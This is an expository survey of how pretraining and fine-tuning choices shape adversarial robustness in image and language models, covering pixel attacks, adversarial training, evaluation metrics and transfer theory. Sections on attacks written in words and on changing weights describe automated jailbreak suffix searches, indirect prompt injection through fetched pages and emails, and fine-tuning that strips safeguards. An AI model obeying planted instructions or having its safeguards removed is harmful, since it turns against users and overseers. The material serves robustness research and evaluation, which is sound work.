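# How pretraining and fine-tuning choices change the adversarial robustness of large pretrained models

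## Pretrained models and the attacks they face

A pretrained model is a neural network that developers train on a broad collection of images or text before anyone has chosen a particular use for it. Other teams then adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. For example, they might turn an image model into a classifier for medical scans or a language model into a customer-service assistant. Reusing a pretrained model saves a great deal of money, but many products can inherit the same weakness from it.

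Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses the input to make it fail. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, because a model can classify photographs very well and still get nearly all of them wrong after an attacker slightly adjusts the pixels. Choices in both pretraining and fine-tuning, from the data to the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), can make such attacks easier or harder. Since fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model, it can be difficult to tell which stage made the final model more or less robust.

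### From pretraining to a finished model

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish every step of building a language model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for a family of open models. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). "Midtraining" then added 100 billion tokens, with extra mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens taught the model to handle long documents. The team then began post-training, the fine-tuning stages that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with roughly 47 days for the stages before post-training and nine for post-training. An experimenter who wants to vary the pretraining has to repeat the longer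 part of this process.

The training stages can overlap. Olmo 3's midtraining data already contained instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning, which the team added to prepare the model for post-training.

Image models usually have a simpler second stage. The pretrained network serves as a backbone, and the developer adds a small output layer that maps its features to the new task's categories. Linear probing trains only that layer, while full fine-tuning updates all of the weights. Developers still have many options to compare. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) combined 40 pretrained backbones with two loss functions and three fine-tuning protocols on six datasets, which made 1,440 configurations to train.

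Researchers looking for effects on robustness have mostly varied the following.

| Stage | Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Objective | Predicting labels, filling in hidden parts, matching images to captions, predicting the next token |
| Pretraining | Inputs | Unaltered data, or data that an attack has altered during training |
| Pretraining | Content of the data | Filtering out dangerous topics, adding text about safe behaviour |
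| Pretraining | Order of the data | Safety data from the beginning, or only near the end |
| Fine-tuning | Weights to update | All of them, the output layer only, a small set of added weights |
| Fine-tuning | Loss | Ordinary, or one that includes attacked inputs |
| Fine-tuning | Data | Harmless task data, examples of refusals, examples of attacks |

### What the training stages do

Supervised pretraining is the oldest method for image models. People label a large set of images, and the network learns to predict the labels. The usual dataset is ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels and creates a training task from the images themselves, for instance by hiding patches of an image and training the network to fill them in.

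Contrastive image-text pretraining takes its supervision from captions. The best-known model of this type is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. A batch of N pairs allows N × N matches between an image and a caption, and only N of those are right. Training raises the cosine similarity of the true pairs (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. With s_ij for the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss is

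$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i, among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption i. The temperature τ, which CLIP learns along with its weights, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

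A model of this kind can work zero-shot, meaning on a task without any training on that task's data. The user writes each class name as a short caption and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of a standard supervised network, ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. Radford and colleagues also found zero-shot CLIP much more robust than supervised models of equal accuracy, but they tested robustness to natural shifts in the kind of picture, such as sketches in place of photographs, and not to inputs chosen to make the model fail.

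Language models learn by next-token prediction. The network receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. This objective does not distinguish a helpful answer from a dangerous one, or an instruction from a passage that merely contains one.

Post-training tries to supply those distinctions. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) sets out a typical sequence with all of its data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but now in good responses to sample prompts. Tülu 3 used 939,344 prompts for this, about 111,000 of which concerned safety or requests a model should refuse.

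Preference optimisation works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which a judge has preferred one (for Tülu 3 the judge was another language model, GPT-4o). In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

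where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, π_θ the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and σ the logistic function. In words, the chosen response should become likelier and the rejected one less likely, relative to where the model started, and β sets how much drifting away from the start costs. Tülu 3 also divides each term by the length of the response, to offset the common bias towards long answers.

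In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a reward signal scores them. The reward can come from a second model that has learned people's preferences. Tülu 3's last stage instead used a program that gives a reward only when it can verify the response, for example by checking that a mathematical answer is correct.

These stages can change safety behaviour even when safety isn't their main aim. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the average over all benchmarks rose from 60.6 after supervised fine-tuning to 65.1 at the end, while the average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after reinforcement learning. The 405-billion-parameter version's safety average changed little over the same stages (87.7, 85.5, 86.7). We can't tell from a six-test average which behaviour got worse, but the drop is reason enough to test models between stages as well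 as at the end.

Developers also differ in how they order post-training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through post-training. One, Apertus 1.5, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and another, a variant of Olmo 3, skipped supervised fine-tuning.

### Small changes to pixels

Attacks on machine learning vary enough that NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of them. The current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. To measure robustness against any of these attacks, a researcher must first choose a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and may change.

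*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example for image classifiers. Given an image x that the classifier gets right, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, an adversarial example is any valid image z within a distance ε of x that the classifier gets wrong. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common measure of distance, it limits the change to each pixel value. A budget of 4/255 means that each red, green or blue value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, can change by at most four steps. Other norms limit the total change (ℓ1) or its Euclidean length (ℓ2). A white-box attacker can see the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

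It may seem odd that four steps out of 255 could matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear classifier, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds a perturbation η, the score changes by w·η. The largest change within the budget comes from moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that

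$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} w^\top\eta=\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.001. The absolute weights then sum to about 150.5, so an attack that changes each value by 4/255 can shift the score by about 2.4 without visibly changing any pixel. The shift is a little smaller in a real picture because values already at the limit of their range cannot be pushed past it. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a score of 1.2 means 77 percent confidence in the right class, and the attack lowers that to about 24 percent. If each value instead moves up or down by 4/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by only about 0.006.

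Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack with a far larger budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent, though people could still read the digits.

Deep networks are not linear, but over short distances many of them behave nearly enough as if they were. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each value should move to increase the error, and take one step that way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, with the update

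$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label and α the step size. The set S contains the allowed perturbations, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The result is empirical, not a proof, and PGD with a badly chosen step size can miss adversarial examples.

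Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to choose such settings themselves. It combines two versions of PGD, which adjust their own step size and use different losses, with another gradient-based attack called FAB and a black-box attack called Square Attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under attack, and an image counts towards it only if all four attacks fail. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and studies of image models now commonly report it.

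Ordinary pretraining offers little protection against these attacks. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested one of OpenAI's CLIP models zero-shot on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it classified correctly, was 76.6 percent, but its robust accuracy under attacks with a budget of 4/255 was zero. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already listed pretraining among the generic techniques that do not significantly reduce vulnerability. Pretraining was done on a far smaller scale then, but training CLIP on 400 million captioned images does not seem to have reduced the vulnerability.

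### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximization searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, a developer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch, trains on the altered images, and generates new ones as the model changes. With ten attack steps, training takes around ten times as much compute. The same objective works for other losses. Wang and colleagues, for example, replace L with CLIP's contrastive loss and perturb the images so that they match the wrong captions.

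Training on random noise is not a substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a digit classifier that misclassified 89.4 percent of adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9 percent, while two versions trained with random noise still misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 percent.

Robustness tends to cost clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts: inputs that the model gets wrong anyway, and inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where a small push can tip them over. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In its common form the loss is

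$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, computed on the unaltered image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The second term therefore penalises predictions that change under attack, regardless of the label, and the weight β sets how much that penalty counts. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5 to 50.6 percent and clean accuracy fell from 91.3 to 81.7 percent. Because one accuracy can be raised at the expense of the other, a comparison of two defences that reports only one of them is of little use.

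### Attacks written in words

Text has no natural equivalent to a limit on pixel changes, such as four steps out of 255. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and someone attacking a chatbot doesn't need to hide the change, so attacks on language models rarely have such a limit. Researchers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

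A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, but *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) automated the work with a search program that adds a string of tokens to the end of a request and adjusts it until the model is likely to comply. The search resembles PGD but changes whole tokens instead of pixel values. It requires a model whose inner workings the attacker can see, but the strings it found also worked to a notable degree on models the attacker could only query, so keeping a model's weights secret does not rule out the attack.

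Indirect prompt injection is an attack on a model's user, unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out. Many systems let a language model fetch web pages, emails or files, where an attacker can plant instructions. The model receives the planted text in the same stream of tokens as the user's request and may act on it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described this attack, which worked on Bing's chatbot among other systems. How often it would succeed in daily use also depends on whether the system retrieves the planted text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that earlier tests often guaranteed retrieval, for instance by having the user ask about the latest email when that email was the malicious one.

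### Changing the weights instead

All of these attacks change only the model's input. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also train it further until its safeguards are gone. This falls outside adversarial robustness in the strict sense, and researchers usually discuss it as tamper resistance. Even benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data and has no malicious intent, can weaken safeguards.

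A training choice can protect against one of these threats but not the other. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that further training consistently undoes existing tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred steps, even those that resist some hostile prompts. They instead filtered text on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, and the resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on such text. But the models could still use the filtered information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might through a search tool. Adding a post-training safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences they tried held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in its context.

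## How robustness is measured across downstream tasks

A pretrained backbone turns an image into a vector, which can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers usually measure robust accuracy by building the backbone into a working system, such as a classifier or a captioner, and attacking that system. The result depends on the task as well as on the pretraining. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised image models with a supervised one of the same size, keeping the pretrained weights frozen. On ImageNet, the most robust self-supervised model, MoCoV3, averaged 40.5 percent accuracy under attack, against 34.5 percent for the supervised model. When the same two backbones were used to detect people in photographs, their scores under attack were almost equal, at 18.5 and 18.0.

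### Testing a classifier

As a zero-shot classifier, CLIP picks the caption closest to the image. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write this as

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

where φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and t_k the caption for class k. The captions stay fixed during the attack, so the attacker can treat the whole system as an ordinary image classifier and run AutoAttack on it.

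Measured robustness depends heavily on the list of classes, because an attack succeeds when any wrong caption is closer to the picture than the right one. A picture of a beagle is easier to push towards another breed of hound than towards a truck. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 15 datasets. The best model kept 86.7 percent accuracy on STL-10, which has ten broad classes, and 9.0 percent on a dataset of aircraft variants. Part of that gap probably comes from lower accuracy on the unaltered aircraft pictures.

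An average over datasets can hide large differences. In the same comparison, TeCoA and FARE, two methods of fine-tuning CLIP against attacks, averaged 37.6 and 37.2 percent. But TeCoA led by 39.1 to 28.6 on ImageNet, and FARE led by 63.7 to 58.2 on CIFAR-10. TeCoA's original recipe trains on ImageNet's labels, so ImageNet is not really a zero-shot test for a model trained that way.

Strong attacks are slow, so researchers often run them on a sample. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 random images per dataset. With a sample of that size, a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

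After linear probing or full fine-tuning, the attacker computes gradients through the output layer and the backbone together. Linear probing allows a cleaner comparison of pretraining methods because the backbone stays frozen. Full fine-tuning is closer to what many developers do, but the score reflects both pretraining and fine-tuning. Training length also matters, so *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests full fine-tuning for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), full fine-tuning for five, and linear probing for 50.

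The term "linear probing" also covers two different tests. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* trains the output layer on attacked images. Çağatan and colleagues train it on ordinary images, which measures how much robustness comes from the backbone alone.

### Attacking the features or the task

It is possible to attack a backbone without choosing a task. The attacker looks for the small change δ that moves the backbone's output f(x) as far as possible:

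$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2$$

Measuring robustness by attacking an encoder's features would be convenient, because one test could cover every downstream task. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) checked whether this works. They fine-tuned DINO, a self-supervised encoder, to resist attacks on its features, then trained a linear layer on top for each task. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 91 percent. The feature attack, with a budget of 8/255, reduced that to 73 percent, but an ordinary PGD attack on the predicted class reduced it to 2 percent.

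This can happen because a linear classifier's output changes only when the features move in certain directions. A feature attack may move the features a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the output, while an attack on the task moves them a much shorter distance but across a decision boundary. Kowalczuk and colleagues saw the same pattern when the encoder was used to estimate each pixel's distance from the camera. The error rose from 0.68 to 0.92 under the feature attack and to 1.71 under an attack on the distance estimates. Resistance to a feature attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attack on the task.

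### Segmentation and detection

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel. The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels it gets right. Most researchers also report the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For class s, with TP_s the correctly labelled pixels, FP_s the pixels wrongly given that class and FN_s the pixels of that class that the model missed,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s=\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s},\qquad \mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\mathrm{IoU}_s$$

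Suppose road covers 90 percent of the pixels in a dataset and pedestrians cover the rest. A model that labels everything as road has a pixel accuracy of 90 percent but an mIoU of only 45 percent, because its IoU for pedestrians is zero.

An attack on segmentation has to change well over 100,000 predictions at once, and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is badly suited to this. Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the right class. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) trace the problem to the loss's gradient at the model's output, which is largest for pixels that are already badly misclassified. PGD's updates are therefore determined mostly by pixels it has already flipped, and it may leave the other predictions unchanged.

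Croce and colleagues combined three segmentation attacks into an ensemble called SEA. The first drops each pixel from the loss once the model gets it wrong. The second also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones, as they do in mIoU. The third uses a loss whose gradient fades as a pixel becomes more wrong. On one adversarially trained model, with a perturbation budget of 12/255, two earlier segmentation attacks reduced pixel accuracy to 56.6 and 45.3 percent, while SEA reduced it to 28.1 percent. The weights and the budget were identical, so the difference comes entirely from the attack.

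Even with a strong attack, the share of pixels labelled correctly can be a poor measure of which objects a model recognises. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found that some adversarially trained models protect large objects much better than small ones. Under attack, a model can label most pixels in a street scene correctly while missing every distant pedestrian.

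Object detectors draw boxes around objects and label them. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. Mean average precision (mAP) summarises how many objects the detector finds and how many false boxes it adds. An attack can lower mAP by making the detector miss an object or report one that isn't there. mAP does not distinguish between these errors, although they would have very different consequences for a self-driving car.

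Some attacks exploit the design of a particular detector. To treat its 61 detectors alike, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) instead uses PGD and a similar generic attack, on the grounds that only relative performance matters for the benchmark. This works if the generic attacks are about equally weak against every design, but a detector against which they are unusually weak will rank too high.

In the same benchmark, an ℓ∞ attack budget of 8/255 was too large to separate better models from worse ones, because almost all of the 76 segmentation models failed completely.

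### Captions and answers

A model that writes text about an image has no fixed list of classes to attack, so Schlarmann and colleagues used captions and answers written by people as the labels and altered the image to make those texts less likely. They ran several rounds, each with a different reference text, and stopped attacking an image once the model's score on it fell below a threshold. The LLaVA model, which uses CLIP as its image encoder, had a captioning score of 115.5 on the COCO dataset (the scale measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100). An attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced this to 3.1. Accuracy on a set of questions about images fell from 74.5 percent to zero.

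A low captioning score may mean only that the description is wrong, but an attacker may also be able to choose what the model writes. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this separately with targeted attacks. In one example, a slightly altered photograph of a busy street led LLaVA to reply with a web link. They also averaged captioning scores together with question-answering accuracies. Because the two have different scales, a change in captioning can dominate the average. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning* reports a separate average for each.

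### Combining many tests into one score

A large comparison produces far more numbers than anyone can read. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests each configuration on six datasets under five conditions: unaltered images, three kinds of attack (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), and common damage such as blur or noise. That makes 30 accuracies per configuration. The sum score adds them up. With a_i(v) for the accuracy of configuration i on test v,

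$$S(i)=\sum_{v}a_i(v)$$

The Borda score, which comes from a voting method, uses only the order of the configurations. Each test acts as a voter and ranks all of them. If test v has m_v distinct ranks, then

$$B(i)=\sum_{v}\big(m_v-\mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big)$$

With three models and no ties, first place in a test earns two points, second place one and last place none. The two scores can disagree even in a very small comparison:

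| Model | Test 1 (unaltered images) | Test 2 (attacked images) | Sum score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | **1.00** | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1 + 2 = **3** |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

A ranks first by sum because of its large lead on unaltered images, even though it is the worst of the three under attack. B ranks first by Borda count because it is never last. But the Borda count doesn't reflect the size of a lead, so A would still have two points if its accuracy on unaltered images were 0.61.

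The Borda score also depends on which other models are compared. A and B each win one test and tie at one point if we remove C. B's lead over A came entirely from including C, which is worse than B on both tests. Adding or removing a few weak configurations can therefore change a Borda ranking of 80 configurations, while a sum score stays the same.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses a third score to check whether configurations that do well under one condition also do well under the others. For a single dataset, it computes the Spearman correlation ρ between every pair of conditions, which compares the order of the configurations under each. The mean absolute correlation over T conditions is

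$$\mathrm{MAC}=\frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{l\neq k}|\rho_{lk}|$$

A MAC near 1 is supposed to indicate that robustness carries over from one kind of perturbation to another, but taking absolute values removes the sign of each correlation. In the example above, the model that does best on unaltered images does worst under attack, so the correlation between the two tests is −0.5, but the MAC is 0.5. The MAC would be 1 if the models' order on one test were exactly reversed on the other. It would also be 1 if all the models did very badly but kept the same order. Reports of the MAC should therefore include the signs of the correlations and the models' accuracies.

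### Accuracy over a range of budgets

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are two points on a curve. Between them, one model may lose accuracy gradually and another may collapse at the smallest perturbation. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, propose a score called expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target ε_g:

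$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\epsilon_g}\int_0^{\epsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon\,d\epsilon$$

In practice, expected robustness is estimated by measuring accuracy at several perturbation budgets and approximating the area under the curve with trapezoids. Suppose two models both have 80 percent clean accuracy and 40 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, but at 2/255 the first has 75 percent accuracy and the second has 50 percent. With those three points, their expected robustness is 67.5 and 55 percent, respectively.

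The formula gives every budget equal weight, as if attackers picked the size of their perturbation at random. An attacker who wants to succeed has little reason to use less than the full budget. The choice of weights can also change which model ranks higher. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on dog breeds in two ways. One version had higher robust accuracy at 4/255 (20.0 versus 15.7 percent), while the other had higher expected robustness (41.6 versus 36.9), largely because it did better on unaltered and lightly altered images. The better choice depends on how often real inputs come from an attacker.

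Robustness also changes during fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured robustness every 50 steps at first and less often later. During ordinary fine-tuning on Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, clean accuracy rose to about 90 percent. Robust accuracy under a small budget of 1/255 peaked at about 25 percent around step 400, then fell to about 10 percent.

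To compare fine-tuning methods, they plot each saved version of a model by its robust and clean accuracy. They discard any version that another one beats on both, and the rest form the accuracy-robustness frontier. If F(r) is the frontier's clean accuracy at robust accuracy r, the score is the area under it:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\int_0^{r_{\max}}F(r)\,dr$$

If one version has 90 percent clean and 10 percent robust accuracy, and another has 70 and 25 percent, then extending the frontier to the axes and joining the two points with a straight line gives an area of 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.21. A third version with 60 and 8 percent would not change the area. The area describes the best versions available during training, so a method can score highly because of an early version that the developer never kept. Anyone who uses the final model gets only one point on the graph, which may not be a good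 one.

### Measuring attacks on language models

To test a chatbot, researchers need a set of harmful requests, an attack that alters them, and a judge that decides whether the model complied. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used 200 test behaviours from HarmBench, one of the main collections, in six categories that include cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. They repeated their tests on JailbreakBench, which has 100 behaviours in ten categories, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both.

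An attack success rate means little without the number of tries. In *Risk Under Pressure*, a trial covers one harmful behaviour and allows the attacker up to λ queries to the model. Over N trials, the success rate is

$$\hat{R}(\lambda)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{trial } i \text{ succeeds within } \lambda \text{ queries}\big]$$

If each query had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the attack success rate would be 10 percent with one query (λ = 1) and about 65 percent with ten (λ = 10). Two papers could therefore report very different rates for the same model. The rate also counts a vague paragraph and usable instructions as equal successes.

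Experiments can produce thousands of responses, too many for people to read, so an automated judge usually scores them. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters as the judge. Searching for stock phrases takes less computation. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) counted a response as a refusal if one of ten patterns, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. This method can misclassify a response when a model apologises and then complies, or declines in unusual words. Lu and colleagues therefore compared their results with labels from WildGuard, a trained classifier, and the two agreed on 97 to 99 percent of responses. This check covers only the models and prompts they tested, and judge errors can be much larger elsewhere.

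Many safety scores involve no attack. Lu and colleagues gave their models harmful requests from AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe part of XSTest, and recorded how many the models refused. A high refusal rate on plain requests is useful, but it does not show that a model would withstand a jailbreak.

A model that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal checks detect this problem by using harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. XSTest includes such requests, as does OR-Bench, a larger collection that Lu and colleagues used to check for over-refusal. General tests of knowledge and instruction-following can also show whether a model produces few harmful answers because it has become incoherent.

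Some studies ask how much a particular training stage weakens a model's refusals. Lu and colleagues define refusal erosion as the refusal rate before the stage minus the rate after it:

$$E=R_{\text{before}}-R_{\text{after}}$$

If one model's refusal rate falls from 95 to 75 percent and another's from 80 to 70, their erosion is 20 and 10 points. The second model lost less, although it still ends up refusing less often. A model that never refused anything would have an erosion of zero, so the score can be interpreted only alongside the starting rate. Lu and colleagues therefore compare models whose refusal rates were closely matched before the stage began.

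Counting queries treats all attacks as equally expensive, which they are not. One step of a gradient search may require the model to process more than a hundred candidate prompts, while an attack that fills in a ready-made template needs a single response. Ehghaghi and colleagues convert both into floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL of them. If C̄(λ) is the average total per request after up to λ queries, with no further cost once an attack succeeds, the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk is

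$$C_{0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar{C}(\lambda):\hat{R}(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}$$

The gradient search and the template attack both succeeded in every trial within ten queries against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no post-training. Reaching 50 percent risk took 59.3 trillion operations with the gradient search and 9.2 trillion with the template attack.

If an attack never reaches 50 percent success within the allowed queries, its score is infinite, so an attack that works 49 percent of the time scores the same as one that never works. An overall figure can also hide weak spots. For one safety-trained model, the compute needed differed about fivefold between categories of harm. The calculation also leaves out human effort. A template takes little compute to run partly because someone has already written it.

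## What theory predicts about robustness passing from pretraining to new tasks

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and developers usually have to repeat it for every task. They would need much less if they could make a model robust once, in pretraining, and new tasks inherited that robustness without further adversarial training. Theorists have proved that this can work in some simple settings for two ways of adapting a model: putting a linear layer on a frozen backbone, and giving a transformer labelled examples in its prompt. They have also studied how much data robust learning needs.

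### A linear layer on a frozen backbone

Suppose a frozen backbone g turns an image x into a feature vector g(x), and a linear layer gives each class i the score W_i·g(x). If an attack changes the image by δ, the right class's lead over class j changes by (W_y − W_j)·(g(x+δ) − g(x)). A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the prediction cannot change as long as

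$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;<\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{W_y\cdot g(x)-W_j\cdot g(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves this condition. For example, if the right class leads by 3 points and the weight vectors differ by a length of 2, an attack has to move the features by at least 1.5 to change the answer.

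They also showed that an attack can raise the average cross-entropy loss by at most 2 × max‖W_i‖ × AS. AS, the adversarial sensitivity score, is the farthest an attack can move an image's features, averaged over images. Computing AS takes no labels, so a developer can estimate it before training a classifier.

Both results are conservative. Nern and colleagues took a model adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and trained a linear layer on it for CIFAR-10. With an attack budget of 8/255, the loss rose by 0.74, while the upper bound on the increase was about 8.6. Only 13.4 percent of the test images met the condition for a guaranteed prediction, but 42.2 percent withstood the attack. The guarantee also requires knowing the largest possible feature movement, which PGD may underestimate.

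Feature distances have another weakness. A backbone can reduce them by shrinking all of its features, and the linear layer can then undo the change with larger weights, which leaves the classifier no more robust. Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, avoid this with a backbone that outputs a probability distribution p(z|x) over feature vectors. They measure how far an attack moves that distribution by its KL divergence, which rescaling does not affect, and prove that for any task

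$$\text{loss under attack}\;\le\;\text{ordinary training loss}+\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x')\big)\Big]}$$

M is a cap on the loss, which the classifier can enforce by giving every class at least a small probability. With M = 3 and an average worst-case divergence of 0.02, the attack adds at most 0.3 to the loss. The last term involves no labels, so a developer can reduce it during pretraining. Reducing it too far harms accuracy, though. If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, an attack on either one can reach their midpoint, and training pushes both images' features towards those of the midpoint.

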